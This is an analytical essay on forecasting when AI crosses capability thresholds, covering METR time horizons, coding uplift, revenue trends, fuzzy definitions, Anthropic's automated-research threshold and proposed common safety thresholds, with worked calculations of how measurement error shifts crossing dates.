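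Lifland explained why he expects such an AI in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. He suggested that present AIs do worse on longer tasks because they are worse than people at making steady progress over a long period, which involves noticing mistakes, correcting them and changing approach when one isn't working. Once an AI is better at this than the best people, its lead over them should grow as tasks get longer. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, an essay from his group, the AI Futures Project, makes a related comparison, saying that nobody judges people's intelligence by the longest task they can complete and that plenty of bad writers have produced very long books.

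Lifland and Jurkovic themselves raised a strong objection in a 2025 footnote. METR measures how often AIs succeed at tasks, not how they compare with people, and people also succeed less often on longer tasks. An AI could be better than everyone at every task length and still fail at most thousand-year projects, so its measured horizon would be finite, though perhaps enormous. Podcast host Daniel Filan gave an example with short tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, but which those people finish in an hour. An AI that succeeds at 30% of these tasks would have a 50% horizon of less than an hour, even though it does far better at them than almost anyone.

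Lifland said he would prefer a definition that counts how long a suitable person would take if they always eventually finished. He also named two big limitations of forecasts based on time horizons: it is difficult to decide how the trend will curve, and people "disagree wildly" about how capable an automated coder must be.

### Brains and scientific papers

Forecasters had the same trouble long before anyone measured time horizons. They usually measured computing power, and the threshold was the amount an AI would need to match people. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the number of operations the human brain performs each second, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

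In her 2020 report on *biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train a brain. Better algorithms can get the same result with less computing, so she converted those improvements into an equivalent amount of extra computing power. The total is known as *effective compute*. Her median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project credits this family of forecasts with a surprisingly good record. Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, took their computing requirement from the same method. All of these forecasts depend on the assumption that a brain is a good guide to what an AI needs.

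In 2023 Epoch AI forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution, without comparing AI to a brain. Its *direct approach* started with a human judge comparing an AI's scientific writing with an expert's. The better the AI, the more text the judge has to read to tell them apart. An AI whose work passes for real science over the length of a whole paper could presumably do much of the science, so Epoch AI set the threshold in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. An internal poll produced an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The pollsters had in mind a typical scientific paper, which is about 5,600 tokens long, but the median of the resulting lognormal distribution is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers.

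That interval is 6.8 doublings wide, a little narrower than Jurkovic's. But the trend that Epoch AI extrapolated was in effective compute, and the conversion widens the interval enormously. It uses a *scaling law*, an equation that predicts a language model's error $L$ from its size $S$ and the amount of training data $T$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{S^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{T^{0.28}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are constants and $E$ is the error that no model can avoid. If a developer divides computing power $C$ between model size and data in the best way, the avoidable error shrinks in proportion to $C^{-0.15}$. Suppose a judge needs ten times as many tokens when the avoidable error is one-tenth as large. Then each tenfold increase in tokens requires about $10^{6.5}$, or three million, times as much computing power, so an interval that spans two orders of magnitude in tokens spans about thirteen in computing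 power.

Epoch AI also had to guess how much more text human judges need than a perfect judge would. The median estimate was 53 times as much, with a 70% interval from about 10 to 290, and Epoch AI called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model. Because the method gives an upper bound on the computing required, Epoch AI then shifted the whole distribution towards lower values. The 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI still ran from 2025 to 2084.

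By late 2025 the AI Futures Project thought benchmark trends had become better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model therefore estimates the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would require. This gave the estimate a better empirical basis, because researchers can measure the time horizons of today's AIs but not their resemblance to a brain. The required time horizon was still a matter of judgment, however, and in the announcement Kokotajlo wondered whether one month would be enough or whether an AI would need 100 years.

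### Coding uplift and revenue

Kokotajlo wrote in the same announcement that he would much rather extrapolate *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, if only there were data. The August 2026 update does so. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. In the simple version of the method, Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. This gives

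$$N = \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) = \log_2 19 \approx 4.25$$

doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. The full AI Futures Model has a median uplift of 32 at the milestone, but it ignores the fact that a company can also use AIs for coding tasks at which they are less efficient than people, so Lifland and colleagues expect the true figure to be a little lower. The difference between 20 and 32 is only 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months.

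Forecasters can agree more closely on this threshold because uplift is directly related to how much of the work AI has taken over. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, then

$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

An uplift of 20 corresponds to AI doing 95% of the work, and an uplift of 32 to 97%. No similar formula connects a time horizon to the share of work that AI can do. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take people longer to fix.

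The formula also has a problem similar to that of the infinite horizon. When AI does all the work, $f$ is 1 and the uplift is infinite. In the AI Futures Model, the uplift stays finite because the AIs take some time to do their share and because the model assumes that coding becomes fully automated at a definite level of capability. The model's curve for the share of automated coding levels off at 105%, so that it passes 100% on the way up. Kwa considers the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

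A reader of the update asked how a speed-up of any size could show that a company would be willing to dismiss its programmers. AI might make people 20 times as productive and still produce nothing without them. This is a fair objection to using uplift by itself, since in the simple formula an uplift of 20 leaves 5% of the work to people, and AI may be unable to do that 5%. Before dismissing its programmers, a company would want to see AI complete projects with no people involved.

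Forecasters also know much less about the current level of uplift than about the current horizon. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR believes those figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey at Anthropic, employees' estimates had a geometric mean of 4, and they probably erred in the other direction. After subtracting 1, these values are 0.04 and 3, which differ by a factor of 75, or 6.2 doublings. That is almost as large as the gap between Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians, and it affects the date in the same way. (Few people would defend either extreme, so this is wider than an 80% interval.)

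The other new measure is revenue, whose current level is much easier to establish. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relation and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first reached the automated coder level. The guess is hard to justify because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power the company devotes to serving customers. The forecasters' median estimate of current revenue growth is fivefold to sevenfold a year. At that pace, a tenfold uncertainty in the required revenue adds 14 to 17 months of uncertainty to the forecast date.

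The three measures gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the thresholds for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift parameters. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached it.

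### Kwa and Lifland on whether uplift narrows the range

Six months earlier, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa had argued for using uplift. He wrote that the time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine the shape of its future growth, and that even rough estimates of uplift could give much narrower intervals. His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and does not use time horizons. It assumes that the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. He estimated that AI could do 25% to 50% of these tasks in January 2026, equivalent to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

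The model's threshold is still very uncertain. Kwa assumed that raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, and each further step along the curve multiplies the requirement again. Reaching 99% automation therefore takes from about 1,000 times the effective compute of January 2026, under his most favorable inputs, to more than 20 billion times, under his least favorable. Most of his simulations fall well inside these extremes, but Kwa lists the relation between effective compute and the automation of real tasks as one of the two key uncertainties in such forecasts.

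Lifland liked the idea of models that rely more on uplift but doubted that they would give much tighter intervals. Kwa responded with a calculation based on the AI Futures Project's website, which gave the uplift at the start of 2026 as 1.6, equivalent to 37.5% automation. He assumed that at most 20% of the work was automated a year earlier and used the roughly eightfold growth in time horizon over that year to estimate the steepness of the S-shaped curve. If progress continued along the curve at the same rate, AI would do 95% of the work when its horizon reached about 14 years, far below Lifland's 125 years.

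Lifland replied that there was very little evidence about current uplift or the trend it follows, and that the S-shaped curve was also an assumption. He found it more plausible that uplift would give similar or slightly better intervals than much tighter ones. The website's figure of 1.6 was also out of date and should have been 1.8. With that correction, Kwa's calculation gives a horizon of about 1.1 years instead of 14. This strengthens Kwa's case that 125 years is too long, but it also supports Lifland's doubt, because a change of 0.2 in a poorly measured quantity changed the answer by a factor of 13.

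Kwa agreed that they needed better data, and both thought uplift could plausibly be the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026. In the August update, Lifland and his co-authors gave uplift the most weight of the three measures because they considered the value corresponding to an automated coder "much less uncertain" for uplift than for time horizons. Their claim is narrower than Kwa's, because knowing the threshold well cannot produce a precise date while estimates of current uplift range from 1.04 to 4.

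## When the threshold has no sharp definition

Better data could settle much of the disagreement between Lifland, Kokotajlo and Kwa, because there is presumably some level of ability at which a company could do without its programmers, even if nobody yet knows what that level is. The wording of other thresholds fits a range of levels, so even someone who knew everything about an AI's abilities couldn't name the day it crossed one.

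### A crossing that lasts for months

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord imagines hikers who see a cloud on a mountain and plan to rope themselves together once they are inside it. As they climb, they meet a faint haze that slowly thickens. Hours later they are plainly above the cloud, but no single step took them into it. They knew their height and how far they could see, and lacked only a rule for how thick mist must be to count as cloud, so a better altimeter wouldn't have helped.

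Suppose a threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 1,000 hours. If it is a definite but unknown number, AI crosses it on a single day, which falls between April 2027 and April 2028 on the trend assumed earlier. Research might narrow that range or reveal the day. If the threshold is fuzzy, so that people who understand its wording could reasonably apply it anywhere between 100 and 1,000 hours, AI spends the whole year crossing it. The formula $D\log_2 R$ gives one year in both cases, but a fuzzy threshold has no unknown number for research to find, so shortening the crossing requires rewriting the definition.

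Many real thresholds are both unknown and fuzzy, and a forecaster can separate these two problems by giving two probabilities. For example, the lognormal threshold from earlier has a median of 2,000 hours. If its wording can be read as meaning anything from half the true central level to twice that level, then by the end of 2027, when the horizon reaches 520 hours, there is a 36% chance that AI will have crossed the threshold on the lowest reading and a 13% chance that it will have crossed on the highest. The 23-percentage-point difference is the chance that people will then be arguing about whether AI has crossed the threshold. Even with perfect measurements, that argument would last 7.2 months, from when AI crosses on the lowest reading to when it crosses on the highest.

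Ord thinks vague terms such as "human-level AI" are still useful, especially when the threshold is far away. A fuzzy range two doublings wide hardly affects a forecast when the start of the range is twenty doublings away. When the start is two doublings away, crossing the range will take as long as reaching it. Ord believes AI is already in the range where it is unclear whether such terms apply. A February article in *Nature* argued that current systems count as artificial general intelligence, and although Ord sets the bar higher, he accepts that the question is debatable.

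### Anthropic's threshold in the autumn of 2026

A threshold can be imprecise even when it contains a number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for automated AI research that the company would meet if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled.

The policy defines doubling as making two years' progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so together they grow ninefold. Doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for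 a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

People who knew this wording still reached different conclusions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers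 at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

On November 5, METR published an estimate, based on benchmark scores, that Anthropic's pace of model improvement had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Given all its evidence, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

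The next day Cotra interpreted the threshold as already crossed, although Anthropic had told investors only that it might be about to cross it. On November 9 the company published a technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the report's assessment is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company's research is going. July 15 and November 10 are almost four months apart, which is slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double at the current pace.

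Measurement error explains some of this. If the upper part of METR's interval is shaped like half a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%, and more data would move that figure towards 0% or 100%. But even with access to the company's internal data, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The policy's wording was part of the problem.

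### Twice as fast as which pace

The policy refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" but does not specify whose AI. METR got its figure of 1.9 by comparing Anthropic's models with the company's earlier ones, and got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

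The ratio also depends on how an analyst fits the data. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay tried a fit with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and a steeper line afterwards. It matched the data quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Anyone who uses this fit has to decide whether the jump counts towards the doubled pace. The jump was real progress, but a company can't rely on a similar one every year.

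The two baselines make a larger difference. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI then supplied 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would have been 1.18. Measured against that baseline, Anthropic's progress is only

$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast. With the same 80% share, the company would have to reach 2.7 times its old pace before this ratio came to 2. Cotra used only the other baseline, the fastest earlier pace, and the threshold is much closer on that reading.

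| Comparison | New pace ÷ baseline |
|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |
| METR, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 |
| dprkay, with a single jump for Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's 1.9 against the estimated pace without AI | 1.6 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |

All of these central estimates are below 2. METR's main conclusion was that progress was "around" twice as fast, which is a sensible way to report such an uncertain number, but the policy has no rule about rounding. The evaluators similarly suggested that describing their 1.97 as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

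A different reading puts the crossing even earlier. Many people would take "AI doubles the pace of research" to mean that researchers get twice as much done. A footnote in the policy rules this out, because doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated that, on every model it used, this increase implied more than twice the output per researcher, provided the new code was as good as the old and no more verbose. One was the Cobb–Douglas model from economics, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times the code gives $8^{0.5}$, or about 2.8 times the output.

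So the company would have passed a threshold of doubled output per researcher by the end of June. But Cotra estimates that to double progress, AI would have to multiply researchers' labor by roughly four to nine, because progress also depends on computing power, both for training models and for testing ideas.

### Expected progress and its cause

Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing doubled progress or by expecting it. Its November 10 determination relied on expectations about future models and on its overall rate of progress, and the company said the determination was not based on what it had observed from current models. There is good reason to count expectations, because benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, as Zinner explains. A company that waits for the scores may adopt its safeguards after the work they were supposed to govern.

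But the policy doesn't say how far ahead the company should look or how confident it should be. Suppose Anthropic is sure that its pace will reach double the baseline in twelve months. If "expect" covers the next year, the company meets the threshold today. If it covers only the next three months, the company meets it in nine months. The filing to investors doesn't name the future models, the size of the acceleration or its date, and METR could not publish the internal forecasts it saw. Outsiders therefore can't tell which reading the company used. (It is also awkward for anyone trying to forecast the crossing date that the crossing itself can depend on a forecast.)

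The condition about the cause is easier to meet than it looks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though they think factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series of notes that has since taken up METR's assessment, proposes instead that Anthropic may have gotten a one-time benefit from training models to reason at length, a year after OpenAI did. When OpenAI began this training in 2024, the best models' pace of improvement roughly doubled, and nobody credited coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

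Epoch AI found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models, so a change in training methods alone can apparently double the pace. If that is what happened at Anthropic, the company's progress should continue at the new speed rather than keep accelerating. We don't yet have the evidence to tell, but the next few generations of models should help to provide it. A separate problem is that the policy's word "plausible" is vague. A reader who thinks nostalgebraist's explanation is somewhat likelier than METR's could still find METR's plausible and count the condition as met.

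### Success rates and kinds of work

Time horizons look much more precise than a phrase like "dramatic acceleration", but an unstated success rate can move a horizon threshold by years. METR's curve gives the horizon at any success rate $q$ as

$$h \times \left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $h$ is again the 50% horizon. The table sets the steepness $\beta$ at 0.86, which makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and shows how much later AI reaches the same task length when the requirement is stricter.

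| Required success rate | 50% horizon ÷ this horizon | Delay at D = 7 months | Delay at D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 13 | 26 months | 13 months |
| 99% | 207 | 54 months | 28 months |

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon in the last row. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The factor of five between the 50% and 80% horizons may be out of date. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were about 12 hours at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, a factor of about ten. At the current pace, that would make the delay in the first row 12 months.

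The right success rate depends on the danger. A criminal who can easily try again may need only a small chance of success per attempt. At 20% per attempt, ten independent attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time, though real attempts are less independent because a given AI always fails at some tasks. A company that lets AI run a chemical plant needs a success rate far closer to 100%. The same AI could therefore be past the threshold for one danger and years short of it for another, even if the tasks are the same length.

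The kind of work matters even more. In METR's July 2025 comparison of domains, the largest gap between horizons was a factor of a hundred or more, equal to at least 24 months of progress at the current pace. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains, so the weaker domains stay behind by about the same number of doublings.

Someone who predicts "AI that can do a month of office work" leaves open a factor of five by not naming a success rate and a factor of a hundred by not naming a kind of work, or nine doublings together. At the current pace, these omissions alone add 32 months of uncertainty to the forecast. That is slightly more than the full width of Jurkovic's interval for the superhuman coder, which reflected real ignorance about what the job requires.

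### Forecasts that change with the wording

In a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the wording of the questions clearly affected the forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% until 2116 when the question was about machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

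Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. Yet the respondents' median dates for the two were 69 years apart. A difference in the required capability can't plausibly explain this gap, because at the seven-month doubling time, 69 years is about 118 doublings, which would multiply a time horizon by more than $10^{35}$. The respondents were evidently not estimating when a single trend would reach two different levels. The word "occupation" may have made them think of laws, customers and particular people's jobs, while "task" made them think of tests. Both medians are now out of date as forecasts, but the gap between them shows the risk of comparing dates from people who answered different questions.

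Ord states the definition behind each forecast he discusses, but his own definition is loose. He is interested in AI that brings "civilisational changes", and his three examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. It would take years to learn that a job loss was permanent. There is no agreed measure of the global rate of technological progress, and Anthropic's case shows how much room for argument remains even with an index and a single company. Judging whether AI could take over means judging an event that may never happen.

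For his own forecast, Ord requires AI to be powerful enough to take over *and* to be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If AI met these two conditions five years apart, replacing "and" with "or" would make the crossing date five years earlier, because meeting either condition would then be enough.

A vague threshold barely weakens Ord's argument, because a few years of uncertainty about the crossing date add little to his 80% interval, which runs from 3 to 100 years. The same uncertainty would make a forecast that puts a crossing 7.4 months away useless.

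### A common line drawn from expected harm

AI companies' own thresholds for dangerous capabilities have similar problems. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, and said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes it. It also acknowledged that many models already provide "significant help" with novel weapons if an earlier wording is read literally, but thought this reading missed the risks its policy was about. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected these statements and proposed minimum thresholds that would be the same for every company and that outsiders could check.

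For deliberate misuse, their starting point is expected harm. For each way of attacking, they multiply the number of attempts per year, $N$, by the chance that an attempt succeeds, $P$, and the harm from a success, $h$:

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

They calculate this with and without AI for each way of attacking, add up the differences, and multiply the total by a factor for how people get access to the model. The factor is 1 if any paying customer can use the model through a public interface, lower if access is restricted, and can be higher if the model is free to download.

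In the cyber case, the evidence on capability comes from a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed the whole attack in none of ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. With public access, the calculation puts the added harm from a model like Mythos Preview at $67.9 billion a year. The reference point for unacceptable harm is $1 billion, a figure from a California law. (The law's figure applies to a single incident, whereas the model adds up a year of mostly small ones, so Anterola and colleagues treat it only as a rough guide.)

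They concede that many of the inputs are uncertain. The starting estimate for the world's cybercrime losses without AI is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the added harm scales in proportion. They chose the figures for individual kinds of attack to add up to this estimate, and the access factors are their own guesses. They also count no benefit from defensive AI, although about 73% of the added harm comes from simple attacks such as phishing, where they believe defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that part, the total added harm would fall to $30.7 billion.

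The conclusion about public access holds despite these uncertainties, because even the lowest estimate of losses puts the added harm well above $1 billion. The uncertainties do undermine the conclusion about restricted access. On the central estimate, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to stay below the limit, but the tenfold interval for losses alone widens this target to between 0.7% and 7%. Nobody has measured whether a given system of customer checks achieves either figure.

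The proposed threshold is much simpler than the calculation. It requires stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the full attack is distinguishable from zero, when every model gets 100 million tokens per attempt and the same software setup. The token budget has to be fixed because the success rate keeps rising with the number of tokens, so a model that fails at 100 million might succeed with more.

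Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a success rate estimated from a few trials, to be above zero. They want to prevent one lucky result from triggering the rule, but the lower end is above zero whenever there is even one success, so one completion in ten attempts is still enough. The chance of triggering the rule also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues ask evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, and using the same number for every company would at least treat them equally.

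The method produces no threshold for biological weapons, because too little evidence exists on several stages between an idea and an attack. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues base the threshold on the rate of progress instead of expected harm. An evaluator would measure AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model departs from that trend. The choice of baseline therefore matters as much as it did in Anthropic's case, although evaluators following a shared procedure would all make the same choice.

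### What a precise line leaves open

The cyber threshold has an unusually sharp crossing date. Based on the results Anterola and colleagues list, AI crossed it in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. Under a common rule, both companies would have had to respond. Instead, OpenAI applied its own threshold and restricted access to some capabilities, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, even though its model scored higher on the test than OpenAI's.

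Yet the date of the first full completion is not the date when catastrophic cyberattacks become likely. Anterola and colleagues say they would keep their threshold even if their harm estimates changed, because it is based on the visible shift from no completions to some. That makes the threshold easy to defend as a tripwire, but it also means the harm estimates don't determine where it is set.

The gap between a precise line and the danger can go into the same arithmetic as everything else. Let $X$ be the level at which a well-defined test says AI has crossed, and let $G$ be the number of doublings from there to the level $H^*$ where the danger begins:

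$$\log_2 H^* = \log_2 X + G$$

The danger then begins $D \times G$ months after the test result, or before it if $G$ is negative. We can make $X$ exact with better wording and still know no more about $G$. For example, METR defines its 80% horizon precisely, but Lifland's figures for the superhuman coder imply an 80% interval more than ten doublings wide for the conversion from real projects to METR's tasks. At the current pace, that interval spans about three years, and all of that uncertainty is in $G$.

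Precise wording still removes the uncertainty that careless wording adds, like the 32 months in the office-work example. It also gives $G$ a definite starting point, so people can collect evidence about it, such as how often real attackers succeed with models that pass the cyber test. And a company that has committed to a numerical test can't later postpone its safeguards by choosing a more convenient reading. Anthropic chose more flexible thresholds because it thought it could not yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed one, and it acknowledges that different companies may judge the same evidence differently.

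Defining every term in Anthropic's policy precisely would determine the day when its stronger safeguards were required, including comprehensive logs of the company's AI development and an ambitious program of security research. But the risk would be much the same just before and just after that day. The policy is meant to address the risk that AI that speeds up AI research could make every other threat develop very quickly, and a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace is hardly safer in that respect than one moving at 2.1 times.

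## How much error the measured level and doubling time add

Even if a forecaster knows the threshold exactly and growth is exponential, the crossing date is still uncertain, because the current level and the doubling time are both measured with error. The examples so far have mostly treated them as exact, at 40 hours and 3.6 months.

An error in the level shifts the date by a fixed amount. If today's best AI has twice the horizon that METR measured, it has one doubling fewer to go, so it will cross every threshold 3.6 months sooner than forecast, however distant the threshold. An error in the doubling time repeats with every doubling that remains. Let $c$ be the true level divided by the measured one, and let $\Delta D$ be the true doubling time minus the measured one. The crossing date then moves by about

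$$N \times \Delta D - D \times \log_2 c$$

months, leaving out a usually small term for the product of the two errors. The table starts from 40 hours and 3.6 months.

| Threshold (50% horizon) | Doublings remaining | Level off by a factor of 2 | Doubling time off by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work-month) | 2.1 | 3.6 months | 0.7 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work-year) | 5.6 | 3.6 months | 2.0 months |
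| 20,000 hours | 9.0 | 3.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 200,000 hours | 12.3 | 3.6 months | 4.4 months |

Errors in the measured level and in the doubling time matter equally when the threshold is ten doublings away, at about 20 work-years. For much nearer thresholds, the error in the level matters more.

### Why the latest level is the hardest to measure

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is 12.5 times the lower, a gap of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months at the current pace. If the true horizon was 66 hours, AI will cross any given threshold nearly nine months earlier than the 12-hour estimate implies, and if it was 5.3 hours, about four months later.

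The intervals that METR published for earlier models in January 2026 were much narrower.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | Width in doublings | Width in months at D = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (late 2023 version) | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes | 2.2 | 8 |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.0 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.1 | 8 |
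| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 13 |

(GPT-5's horizon is higher here than the 2 hours 17 minutes given earlier because METR re-estimated it with more tasks.)

The newsletter Understanding AI explains that to find a 50% horizon, METR needs a mix of tasks that the AI can do and tasks that it can't. By February 2026, METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Its collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. Those successes are good evidence against a horizon of three hours. But METR had very few tasks left for determining whether the success rate falls to one half at 12 hours or at 60, so the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. David Rein of METR warned readers that the organization meant it when it called the measurement "extremely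 noisy".

Adding long tasks narrows the interval, but the benefit can be brief. In January METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 shrank from 3.5 doublings to 2.1. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the increase.

The method of analysis also matters more near the ceiling. In March 2026 METR reported a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which delays a crossing by a little over a month, and affected earlier models less. Fitting a single steepness $\beta$ for all AIs, instead of a separate one for each, might help. Fithian found that this predicted results left out of the fitting better than METR's standard method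 on 11 of 12 measures. It should be especially useful for the best models, because they fail too rarely to show how sharply their own success falls off.

The longer tasks in the November 2026 update raised the ceiling, but according to Faisal, most of the human times for the new collection are estimates. That was already true of the longest tasks in January, when METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. More attempts by AI make the success rates more precise, but they don't correct the error when someone estimates that a 40-hour task takes 80 hours. Rounding adds some uncertainty too. If "about a work-week" could mean anything from 30 to 50 hours, that range alone makes a 2.7-month difference to the forecast.

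Cotra doubts that the scale will still mean much beyond a few weeks, because longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Debugging one failing test is hard to share, but a team can usually divide a month-long software project, and almost always divides one that takes several years. A colleague of hers at METR proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take instead of one person. On that scale, a work-month threshold might be much less than two doublings above today's level, or might not correspond to any single level.

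### The doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year

METR's January estimate of the doubling time, for models released since 2023, is 131 days, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. METR gets such intervals by *bootstrapping*, or drawing random samples from its own data many times and recalculating the result for each sample. Each doubling that remains before a threshold adds 54 days to the width of the forecast. Starting from today's level, the added width is 3.7 months for a threshold of one work-month, 10 months for a work-year and 16 months for 20,000 hours.

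In early 2026, the measured level often added more error to forecasts than the doubling time did. At 131 days per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6's level spans about 476 days of progress. Uncertainty in the doubling time adds that much error only when the dangerous level is nearly nine doublings away, which from 12 hours is a horizon of about three work-years.

The bootstrap doesn't measure how the results would have changed if METR had collected a different kind of task. The new tasks shortened the doubling time from 165 days because they lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. If all the horizons had risen by 55%, the level would have changed but the doubling time would not. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty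 from the old ones.

The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days. This gives limited support for the old interval, which describes how far the estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, because METR kept 155 of its 170 old tasks, though it revised some of them.

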